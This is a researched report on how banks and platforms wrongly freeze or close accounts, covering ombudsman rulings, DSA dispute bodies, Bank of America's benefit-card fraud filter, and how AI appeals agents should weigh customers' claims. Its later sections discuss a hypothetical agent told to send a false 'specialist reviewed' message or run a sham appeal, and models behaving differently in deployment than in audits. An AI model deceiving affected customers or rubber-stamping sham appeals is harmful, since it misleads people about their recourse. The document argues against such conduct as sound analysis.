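New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme reached different results for two customers whose banks suspected fraud. One was the cryptocurrency buyer who lost access to her account twice, whom the scheme calls Isabel. After the second block, in August 2025, she confirmed the $2,000 purchase by phone and the bank promised to restore her access, but it blocked her again later that day. It answered her questions five days later, after she complained. She said she had been unable to pay for essentials.

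The ombudsman thought the bank was right to ask about a possible scam but criticized how it communicated. A staff member took most of a 30-minute call to explain the concern and sometimes sounded condescending, and the bank's email didn't say how Isabel could access her money. The bank raised its offer from $250 to $500 and agreed to train staff and revise its emails.

James, the man who sold an identification card for $50, got no remedy. He promptly sent his bank screenshots of his emails with the buyer, but the bank said it could not verify the information it needed, and closed his account about six weeks after telling him of its suspicion. He said the freeze had disrupted his benefit payments, and asked for $10,000. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme found that the bank had acted reasonably, explained its reasons and given him enough time.

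Neither decision depended on whether the customer was innocent. Isabel won although the bank had good reason to question her payment, and James could have lost even if his sale was honest. Ombudsmen mostly ask whether a bank behaved reasonably. The share of complaints they uphold therefore measures unreasonable conduct, which only partly overlaps with wrongful exclusion.

### Disputed entries in American credit reports

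Americans can dispute a mistake in their credit report for free. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. It usually sends the dispute to the lender that supplied the entry, so the company that made the mistake is often the first to review it. Independent review comes from a court, where a person can sue for their losses. A company that wilfully broke the law may owe $100 to $1,000 even if the person can't prove a loss.

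In the FTC's 2012 study of credit reports, every volunteer checked their reports with a trained helper, so the study avoids the main weakness of appeal statistics. About three-quarters of those who disputed a possible error got at least one correction.

That success rate is far higher than the British ombudsman's, but a false debt is easier to disprove than an accusation of fraud, and the trained helpers probably discouraged hopeless disputes. People who dispute an entry without help may do worse, especially if the lender that made the mistake simply confirms its own record.

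Sanchez-Adams wants similar rights for people whose banks share suspicions about them. A bank that closed or refused an account because of shared information would have to tell the customer, investigate any dispute and put the decision right if the information was false.

### Outside appeals against platforms in the European Union

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets people take a platform's decision to an outside dispute body. National authorities certify these bodies, and the platforms pay for the procedure. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage with the body in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first reports from five of the nine bodies certified by then.

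Outside review reaches very few users. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the Act's first two years, people contested about 165 million moderation decisions within the platforms, which reversed around 30%. That left about 115 million failed appeals, but the five dispute bodies reported only tens of thousands of eligible cases. Many of the failed appeals presumably concerned a single post, which users didn't think was worth filling in another form for.

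Appeals Centre Europe, a review body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 of them were eligible. It took 65 days on average to decide a case.

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
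| It saw the content and disagreed | 1,714 | 17% |
| The platform didn't send the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. Including default decisions, users won 88% of the time. Neither figure is a good guide to what happens to people who lose an account. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150, and the centre disagreed with them in about 35% of those. If platforms tend to supply content when they expect to win, the 35% understates how often the centre would have disagreed with them in the rest.

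Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent the user's profile description instead. In those cases, a default win shows only that the platform didn't cooperate. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or alleged child abuse material. Meta closed the accounts of Athenia Rodney, an American, after hackers took them over, and a European in the same position could not use the centre.

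Winning also matters much less if the platform ignores the result. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't get consistent data on whether platforms comply, but User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, does. The final outcome matched its recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. Eder and colleagues also report that complainants ended up with what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

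Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation services. Both organisations benefit if this system grows. Still, the same body handled the TikTok and Meta cases, so its counting method is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Differences in the kinds of dispute could explain some of it.

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of completed cases, and in 72.1% of those with a full legal review. Such high rates call for caution. According to the European Commission, users can choose any certified body with the right expertise, while platforms pay the bill. A body that usually sides with users could therefore attract more business. National authorities have some control over this because they can withdraw a body's certification.

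In 35.8% of cases completed at User Rights, the platform reversed its own decision before a ruling, after User Rights forwarded the user's explanation. One platform did this in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. The first platform's own appeals staff could probably have fixed a large share of its mistakes if somebody had read what the user wrote.

### Getting the money and the account back

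Frozen money is the most urgent problem to fix and can take the longest. By October 2026, Kyle Horn, the precious-metals dealer in San Diego, had been unable to reach roughly $50,000 for 18 months, and he is suing Bank of America for it. Place reports that Horn says the closure almost ruined the business, and that he wants to win protections for other customers too through the lawsuit.

If Horn is right, returning the $50,000 would not make up for the delay. A business that borrowed the same amount for 18 months at 10% a year would pay $7,500 in interest, and one that couldn't borrow might lose far more in missed trade.

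When a customer reports an unauthorised electronic payment, US law gives the bank ten business days to investigate. The bank can take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, but only if it credits the disputed money to the customer in the meantime. Sanchez-Adams argues that a wrongful freeze should count as the same kind of error, because the customer asked for a sum and the bank transferred zero. She says regulators could adopt this reading without a new law, though banks seem to think the existing one doesn't apply. She would make exceptions for court orders, law enforcement and money the customer obtained by fraud.

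After ten days, the bank is often still investigating whether the customer obtained the money by fraud. If it has to release everything then, some victims will lose money that it had frozen.

Releasing a small allowance would be safer. Suppose the hypothetical bank with ten million accounts disputes all the money in a flagged account, but lets the customer withdraw £100 a week for four weeks. About 26.5% of flagged customers are fraudsters, so the expected loss is £106 per flagged customer. If a freeze costs an innocent customer £40 a day, and the allowance prevents a quarter of that harm, the expected benefit over the four weeks is about £206 per flagged customer. If an investigation raises the chance of fraud to 60%, the expected loss rises to £240 and the benefit falls to £112, so the bank should stop the allowance. Customers should have access throughout to any money that nobody disputes.

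Even when the British ombudsman upholds a complaint about a closure, the bank "very rarely" reopens the account, Lipson reports. The customer typically gets compensation and an apology instead. One obstacle is that a bank could reopen the account and then close it again with proper notice. Many customers will also have found another bank by the time the ombudsman decides.

A marketplace or social media account is harder to replace, because the owner can't take its reviews or followers to a competitor. For someone like Camille Hanson, who taught English to nearly a million followers, reopening the account is most of the remedy. The EU's dispute bodies can recommend that a platform reopen an account, but they can't force it to.

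### Correcting records that other firms have copied

Removing a fraud marker doesn't undo the refusals it has already caused. The Monese and Santander decisions required each firm to remove its own marker, but didn't require it to contact anyone who had relied on the marker.

Santander flagged Mr G because his details resembled those in fraudulent applications to other firms. The ombudsman's order didn't cover those firms' records, so another lender could notice the same resemblance and accuse him again.

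US credit law has a useful partial solution. When a bureau deletes or corrects an entry, the person can ask it to notify any lender that received their report in the previous six months. A fraud database could record which members had searched for the marker and notify them automatically, so that they could reconsider their refusals. The firm that made the mistake should also correct the label in the data it uses to train its fraud model.

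### Why small payments change so little

The payments in these cases were modest.

| Customer | What went wrong | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Isabel | Poor communication about a freeze | NZ$500 |
| Mr G | A false-identity marker without a proper check | £200 |
| Mr B | A fraud marker based on suspicion | None |
| A customer in Lipson's investigation | The bank didn't consider that he might be a victim of fraud | £100 |

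Four cases are too few to show what the average customer receives, but they are consistent with Lipson's account of apologies and compensation. The sums should also be compared with the losses. For example, Santander's £200 was for the distress caused by a marker that affected Mr G's remortgage.

Small compensation payments give banks little reason to make fewer mistakes. If the bank that shut out 100,000 people was wrong in 30,000 of those cases, and it pays £200 to each of the 600 people who win, it pays £120,000 in total, or £4 per wrongful exclusion.

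In the earlier break-even example, where a missed fraud cost the bank £1,000 and a false alarm £10, the threshold was about a 1% chance of fraud. Adding £4 in compensation to the cost of a false alarm raises it to only 1.4%. If the bank had to cover the full £400 that a wrongful freeze costs the customer, the threshold would rise to 29%.

The cost of handling complaints may influence the bank's decisions more than compensation does. The British ombudsman charges firms for most cases. A fee of £500 for each of the 2,000 complaints would cost the bank £1 million, or £33 per wrongful exclusion, and raise its threshold to about 4.5%. However, fees are an imprecise incentive because the bank pays them even when it was right.

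### Repairing the rule: Bank of America's fraud filter

An ombudsman who decides one complaint rarely changes the software that caused it. Regulators can get the software changed, and two did so in 2022 after Bank of America used an automated filter to freeze unemployed people's benefits.

Bank of America issued prepaid cards on which 12 states paid unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, thieves stole from many of the cards, while other criminals falsely reported thefts to get more money. The bank had been investigating reports by checking where the withdrawal took place, watching cash-machine footage or contacting the cardholder. On 28 September 2020 it introduced a filter that automatically rejected any report with at least one of three warning signs and, for most of the next six months, froze the card as well, according to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* (2022).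 Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of their benefits too.

Bank staff had acknowledged in an internal presentation that month that they would need to examine individual accounts to identify fraud, but that the number of cases made this "unmanageable". The CFPB found that the bank had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports from cardholders based on the filter alone. Some people with frozen cards faced eviction or lost their cars.

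People had almost no working way to appeal. Until March 2021, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency, which had resolved only 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. The bank made exceptions for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. It also ran the filter on more than 11,000 reports that it had already investigated and paid, then took the money back. In December 2021, it was still correcting those reversals only for people who asked.

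The CFPB banned the bank from rejecting a report or freezing a benefit card based on a fraud filter alone. It also required the bank to find the people affected, including those who no longer had a card, so that compensation would also reach people who never appealed, whom a complaints system would miss. Each person was to receive the money from the wrongly rejected reports and a lump sum for the harm the freeze caused. They could claim more by sending evidence of larger losses to an independent administrator, and the bank could not make them give up their right to sue.

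The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* estimated that people would receive hundreds of millions of dollars in total. The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it $125 million and also ordered compensation. The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings. The CFPB's order against Wells Fargo that year averaged less than $160 for each person affected.

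The regulators' orders still came late, more than 21 months after the filter started, and covered only part of the bank's business. The CFPB's ban applies to unemployment benefit cards, so it would not protect a business account like Kyle Horn's.

The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The agency ends an order when a bank has complied, but also when the agency considers the remaining terms outdated or moves them into a new order (OCC, 2025). The end of an order therefore doesn't prove that the bank has fixed everything.

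Cardholders are also suing Bank of America for triple and punitive damages. The Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* reports that on 18 August 2026 a federal judge let most of the claims by more than 100,000 Californians go to trial. *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion*, by the cardholders' lawyers at Altshuler Berzon, says the surviving claims include violations of state and federal due process. Because the bank was distributing California's benefits under an exclusive state contract, the cardholders have a much stronger case than most bank customers would for arguing that it was acting for the government. The judge hasn't decided whether they are right.

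In June, Bank of America asked the court to stop the cardholders from suing as a group, arguing that new evidence of benefits fraud made a joint trial impossible, according to Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*. Some of the claims may well be fraudulent, but separating them from the honest ones would require the case-by-case review that the bank had replaced with its filter.

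## Aligning a gatekeeper with the people it judges

Bank of America's fraud filter did what the bank wanted, even though it wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports from people on unemployment benefits. Software that followed the bank's instructions more faithfully would have done the same damage. The states chose the bank, the bank chose the filter, and the cardholders had no way to give it instructions.

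AI researchers call a system *aligned* when it pursues the goals or follows the values it is supposed to. When a chatbot helps someone with an essay, it is usually obvious whose goals those are. It is less obvious for a gatekeeping system, which works for a company but makes decisions about other people.

### Instructions, law and justified claims

A gatekeeping system can follow its operator's instructions, obey the law, or respect the justified claims of everyone it affects, and doing one doesn't guarantee the others. A *justified claim* is a demand that still looks reasonable in light of everyone else's needs. An honest customer has a justified claim to her wages, and a fraud victim has one to the stolen money. A thief who wants the account to stay open has no such claim.

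When an American bank's software closes an honest person's account without giving a reason, it may be following both the bank's instructions and the law. An AI agent that told the customer the bank had filed a suspicious activity report about her might help her, but the disclosure would break federal law.

Even serving the operator can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes between alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A bank might instruct its system to stop first payments above £900, intend to stop fraud, and have an interest in keeping profitable customers. A system that served the intention would let through an honest £950 payment to a builder. But one that served the bank's interests perfectly could still shut out an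 honest customer whose small balance earns the bank nothing.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Two popular accounts of alignment are that AI should do what people intend, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle* that both are incomplete because they give too little guidance to a system that deals with several parties. An appeals agent can't be as helpful as possible to both the bank and the customer being turned away. If two people dispute £5,000, any decision about the money will harm one of them.

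Gabriel and Keeling's deeper objection is that a company can't justify a system to the people it affects just by showing that the system did what the company intended. Those people also hold different moral views, so no single moral theory will satisfy them all. Gabriel and Keeling therefore want AI to follow principles produced by a fair process.

One way to picture a fair process is to imagine people choosing the rules without knowing what position they will occupy, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a *veil of ignorance*. Someone who might be an honest customer, a fraud victim or a shareholder in the bank would probably accept a short freeze on a suspicious payment. They would be much less likely to accept a permanent account closure that nobody would reconsider, because it would do the honest customer great harm and barely help the victim once the stolen money is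 safe.

This is a better starting point than the operator's wishes, but it doesn't set a threshold, and real processes are rarely so fair. The British Treasury weakened its test for closing accounts without notice, from belief to suspicion, after firms objected. Firms knew the rule would affect them, but a person whose bank will wrongly suspect them in 2028 had no particular reason to reply to the consultation.

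### Putting the operator's intent first

OpenAI, by contrast, aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Its models should follow a *chain of command*, in which OpenAI's published rules outrank instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on the models), and developers outrank users. OpenAI updated those rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, but still calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). It also warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

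The case for this view is strong in banking. If an appeals agent decided for itself whom to reinstate, a fraudster with a moving story and a forged invoice might persuade it. Staff couldn't predict its decisions, and it would be hard to say who was responsible for a bad one, whereas an instruction comes from someone who can answer for it.

The customer, however, has no place in the chain of command unless she is the user, and even then the bank outranks her. Defenders can reply that lawmakers and the bank, rather than the model, should protect her. This division of labour is reasonable and compatible with much of what Gabriel and Keeling want, because a bank could adopt fair principles and have an obedient system apply them. The two views conflict when the bank's instructions are unfair but legal.

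### Where the costs put the threshold

An obedient system can be unfair simply because of where the operator sets its threshold. Under the break-even rule for stopping payments, refusing someone is cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × C, where *p* is the chance of fraud, *L* the loss from a missed fraud and *C* the cost of refusing an honest person. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + L).

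Suppose a missed fraud costs £5,000, and refusing an honest person costs the bank £250 in staff time and lost business. The bank minimises its expected costs by refusing anyone whose probability of fraud is above 250 / 5,250, or about 5%. If the refusal also does £4,750 of harm to the customer, its full cost is £5,000, and counting that harm raises the threshold to 50%.

Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 10% chance of being fraudsters. Refusing them all prevents £500,000 of fraud and costs the bank £225,000, a net gain to the bank of £275,000. The 900 honest customers lose £4.275 million in total. A perfectly accurate estimate of the risk would not help them, because the bank sets its threshold without counting their losses.

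The 5% figure also assumes that the bank bears the whole loss from a missed fraud. If victims bear some of it, the bank has less reason to refuse anyone.

| Bank's share of the £5,000 fraud loss | Threshold that is cheapest for the bank |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 71% |
| None | It never refuses |

When everyone's losses are counted, the right threshold is 50% in every row. The bank happens to reach it when it bears 5% of the fraud loss, because it also bears 5% of the cost of refusing an honest person (£250 of £5,000). The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *L*, so the bank sets the right one whenever it bears the same share of both. If it bears a smaller share of the fraud loss than of the cost of refusal, it lets through too much fraud, and if it bears a larger share, it refuses too many honest people.

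British banks are closer to the second position, because they must reimburse most scam victims but usually pay little to the customers they wrongly shut out. Lawmakers who require reimbursement should consider also requiring proper compensation for wrongful exclusion.

A single threshold also leaves out the option of asking the customer. Suppose an inquiry costs the bank and the customer £100 between them and is always accurate, while refusing an honest customer or accepting a fraudulent one costs £5,000. The inquiry is then the cheapest choice whenever the chance of fraud is between 2% and 98%. If inquiries are wrong a fifth of the time, the range narrows to between 22% and 78%. Refusing someone without asking makes sense only when the chance of fraud is above that range.

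### What developers ask of language models

Banks now use language models to sort alerts and answer customers. Unlike a logistic regression, a language model can follow a written code of ethics, and the companies that develop these models publish rules for how the models should treat people.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic trains its Claude models on, divides people into *principals* and everyone else. Principals are the people and companies that Claude acts for and whose instructions it should weigh: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude (which Anthropic calls operators), and users. A bank that built its appeals agent on Claude would be an operator in Anthropic's sense as well as in the ordinary sense of running the system.

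Claude should still consider the interests of people who are not its principals. When it negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. A business can't direct it to cause significant harm to third parties. Askell and colleagues compare this to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. The weight of a possible harm depends partly on how likely, severe and reversible it is, and on how vulnerable the people affected are. A bank can lift an account freeze, but it can't easily undo an eviction that the freeze caused.

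The business may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Whatever the business's instructions, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should never deceive them in ways that could do real harm, or assist clearly illegal actions against them, including breaches of consumer protection law.

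A customer's protection depends on how the bank builds its software. She is a user if she types her appeal into a chat with Claude, but a third party if the bank gives Claude her letter as a document in an overnight batch. The rules against harm still apply in the second case, but the specific guarantees for users don't clearly cover her, although she has just as much at stake. Anthropic could close this gap by extending those guarantees to anyone whose case the model helps decide.

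OpenAI's rules also cover outsiders. The *Model Spec* (2025) listed preventing serious harm to "users or others" as a goal. Newsroom America reports that one of the five values in the 2026 version is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved its rule about controlling and communicating side effects to a level where a user can explicitly override it. If the user is a bank employee, a customer may have reason to worry. The change may make little difference in practice, though, because users already had much of this power.

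A bank can't assume that a model will treat its customers well just because the developer has published good rules. OpenAI concedes that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude and adds that its constitution doesn't fully fit some of its specialised models.

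### An AI agent told to deny an appeal

In a hypothetical case, a bank freezes the account of Daniel, a decorator, after a new client pays him £5,000. He appeals to the bank's appeals agent, which runs on a language model, and sends it the invoice, photographs of the finished rooms and the client's phone number. What the agent should do depends on its exact instructions.

If the agent is told not to reveal how the bank detects fraud, it should comply, because the bank has an obvious legitimate reason. The agent can still ask Daniel about the £5,000.

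**"Reject this appeal. Our investigator called the client, who denies hiring him."** This is a plausible decision by someone who has evidence the agent lacks. The agent should send the refusal, and the bank should let the agent tell Daniel what the client said.

If told to reject every appeal and say that a specialist has read it, the agent should refuse to send that message. Daniel might not go to an ombudsman if he believed a specialist had considered his invoice. Anthropic's rules against harmful deception cover this, and OpenAI's value of honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model does, seems to cover it too.

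"Reject every appeal" is the hardest instruction, because it doesn't ask the agent to lie. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask whether an instruction makes sense for a legitimately operating business, and to give the business less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. It is hard to think of a legitimate reason to run an appeals process that nobody can win. In the EU or Britain, rejecting every appeal could also breach a customer's right to contest an important automated decision. In the United States, where a bank often has no duty to hear an appeal, a model that put the bank's intent first might well comply.

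Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely settle concrete cases without interpretation. Here, words such as "legitimate" and "significant harm" are open to interpretation, so two models with similar rules, or even the same model on two occasions, might treat Daniel differently.

The agent should respond to the last instruction by declining to issue a rejection that ignores the evidence, telling Daniel that it can't reconsider the freeze, and asking the bank's staff to look at his case. It shouldn't unfreeze the account itself, because Daniel's invoice might be forged and the bank hasn't given it that power. The Model Spec allows some of this. Under a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should raise overlooked consequences but leave the decision to the person in charge.

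That would protect Daniel only a little. The bank could replace the agent with a form letter, which would reject every appeal without objecting.

### Correction by the people affected

Both developers already want their models to accept correction. Anthropic gives as its reason that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and fix. The corrections it has in mind come mainly from people responsible for overseeing the model. The argument for opening gatekeeping systems to correction by affected persons has four premises:

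1. The system can seriously harm people who neither chose it nor instruct it.
2. The operator owes those people a justification for the harm.
3. The operator can't justify a mistake to someone whom it gave no chance to correct it.
4. The operator can't find all its mistakes without those people's help.

If all four are true, a system that ignores evidence from the people it affects will keep making decisions that nobody can justify to them. It may serve its operator well, but it is not aligned with the justified claims of the people it affects.

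The first premise is plainly true of a frozen current account and much less so of a single declined purchase. One objection to the second is that a company owes no justification to people it would rather not deal with. This is fairly convincing when someone is refused an extra credit card, but weak when a bank is holding a customer's wages, which is where the case for a duty of fair process is strongest.

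A bank could object to the third premise on the grounds that its system is right about 99.5% of honest customers and that everyone benefits from less fraud. This might justify flagging Daniel, but not ignoring his invoice when a £10 call to his client could settle the matter. The premise therefore holds when checking is cheap compared with the harm, and weakens as checking becomes more expensive.

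The fourth premise has the best support, because a lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. A bank can find some mistakes through random audits and better models, without outside help. But no database records which rooms Daniel painted, so for now the bank has to ask him or his client.

A bank needs a good complaints department, but that department depends on the software. It can't correct a record that the system didn't keep, and its work achieves little if the system flags the same customer for the same reason next month. When Mrs R complained about the holds on her company's payments, NatWest would not promise to end the holds.

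The people a system judges also shouldn't have the same power over it as its overseers. An overseer can stop the system without proving anything. A customer has a personal stake in the decision and may be lying, so she should be able to change it with evidence, but not just by demanding a different answer.

### Fraud victims and fraudsters

Fraud victims are affected persons too, and they need a way to correct the opposite mistake, an account wrongly left open. Someone who discovers stolen money in such an account should be able to get it frozen quickly. The journalist threatened on Instagram had to ask Meta employees she knew for help twice before the company acted.

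*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, proposes respecting conflicting claims in proportion to their strength and sometimes using randomness. A bank can often divide the money in an account, but it may not be able to divide its reviewers' time. If 300 people with equally strong appeals want 100 places in today's queue, drawing lots is fairer than starting with the largest balances or, as Bank of America did, making exceptions for people who reached its executives through politicians or the press. Drawing lots would be a bad way to decide who owns a disputed £5,000, because evidence can settle that.

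Fraudsters will appeal too, and AI has made appeals easier to write. If a forged invoice has a 5% chance of fooling the reviewer, a fraudster who gets ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding. Leniency may also attract more fraud, because criminals who hear that a bank readily reinstates accounts will open more of them there. The cost formula leaves out this effect because it treats the probability of fraud as fixed. Neither problem is a good reason to refuse a first appeal, and a bank can address both by requiring new evidence for a second appeal and checking it with an outside source.

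### Harms that resist pricing

The £4,750 of harm to the customer was invented, and the threshold depends heavily on it. With £1,000 of harm the threshold would be 20%, and with £20,000 it would be 80%. Reasonable people could disagree by that much about the harm from a freeze that might lead to an eviction.

Money is also a biased measure of harm. A £300 freeze might leave one customer unable to buy food, while another hardly notices a £3,000 one. A bank that counted only the pounds would treat the poorer customer's loss as smaller and refuse her at a lower probability of fraud. Gabriel argues elsewhere that designers must pay particular attention to the worst-off when egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems. In banking, guaranteeing customers access to their undisputed money would protect the worst-off better than putting a price on their losses.

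The formula also gives equal weight to the harm a bank does to an honest customer and the harm a criminal does to a victim. Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to protect them, which would be a reason for a higher threshold. But a bank that runs the account receiving the stolen money is more than a bystander, so this distinction shouldn't raise the threshold much.

The formula is still useful for questioning an operator's choice. Writing τ for the threshold and turning the formula around gives

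C = τ × L / (1 − τ).

If a bank refuses people once their estimated chance of fraud reaches 1%, and a missed fraud costs £5,000, it is acting as if shutting out an honest person costs about £50. That figure is clearly too low, even without an exact estimate of what losing a current account costs.

### Law or design

Law has clear advantages over a developer's rules. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as an alignment tool in practice, not a source of legal liability. Daniel couldn't sue anyone simply for ignoring it. A statute also covers old-fashioned scorecards and hand-written rules, and a bank can't escape it by changing suppliers.

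The law can change the threshold without anyone programming ethics into the software. If a bank had to pay every wrongly refused customer the full £4,750, it would minimise its own costs by setting the threshold at 50%. If only one in ten of those customers claimed, it would set the threshold at about 13%.

Lawmakers also need designers, because a court can't review the data behind a decision if the software never stored it. Vague rules can also leave companies unsure what is required, and the developers' documents have the same weakness. *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, complaint procedures should be accessible, predictable and transparent. Such procedures would help Daniel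 more than a general commitment to care.

The most sensible arrangement is for the law to set the duties and the compensation, and for operators to build systems that can meet those duties and prove that they do. The model itself should refuse only as a last resort, such as when it is ordered to deceive customers or run a sham appeal.

### Requirements that someone can measure

An auditor could test most of what remains after these objections. The measures below are for a bank, but a lender or marketplace could use similar ones.

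| Requirement | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold counts harm to customers | The cost of a wrongful refusal that the threshold implies | £50 for a frozen current account |
| Risk scores are accurate | The share of audited cases at each score that were fraudulent | Only 20% of cases scored at 50% were fraudulent |
| The bank knows its mistakes | Errors in a random sample of exclusions, including uncontested ones | It counts only successful complaints |
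| Victims get protection too | Missed fraud, and the time taken to act on a victim's report | Fewer freezes but much more stolen money |
| Evidence can change a decision | Results of test appeals with and without good evidence | The results are the same |
| Messages are true | Customer messages compared with the case records | "A specialist reviewed your case" when none did |
| A freeze leaves people money to live on | Time until customers can use undisputed money, including the slowest 5% | A good average that hides waits of several weeks |
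| Corrections last | Repeat flags for the same reason, and errors left in shared records | The bank clears a customer, then freezes her again |

The evidence test is the most direct check on an appeals agent. An outside tester could submit 200 appeals for honest test customers with good evidence, 200 for similar customers with no evidence, and 200 for fraudulent ones with forged evidence. A working system might reinstate 85% of the first group, 20% of the second and 5% of the third. An agent told to deny everything would reinstate nobody, and one that accepted every appeal would reinstate everyone. A bank that published only its overall reinstatement rate could hide either problem.

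The tester has to use the live system with the bank's own instructions. Razeghi shows that auditors can miss failures if the answers they examine differ from those the model gives in use. An agent that passes its developer's tests may behave differently once a bank adds the instruction "reject every appeal".

Nobody has yet shown what scores a good bank could achieve on these measures, so regulators should probably collect a year of results before setting minimum standards. They should also expect banks to look for easy ways to improve their numbers. A bank could reduce its wrongful freezes by never opening accounts for people whose payments are likely to look unusual, so the auditor's sample has to include applicants the bank turned away.
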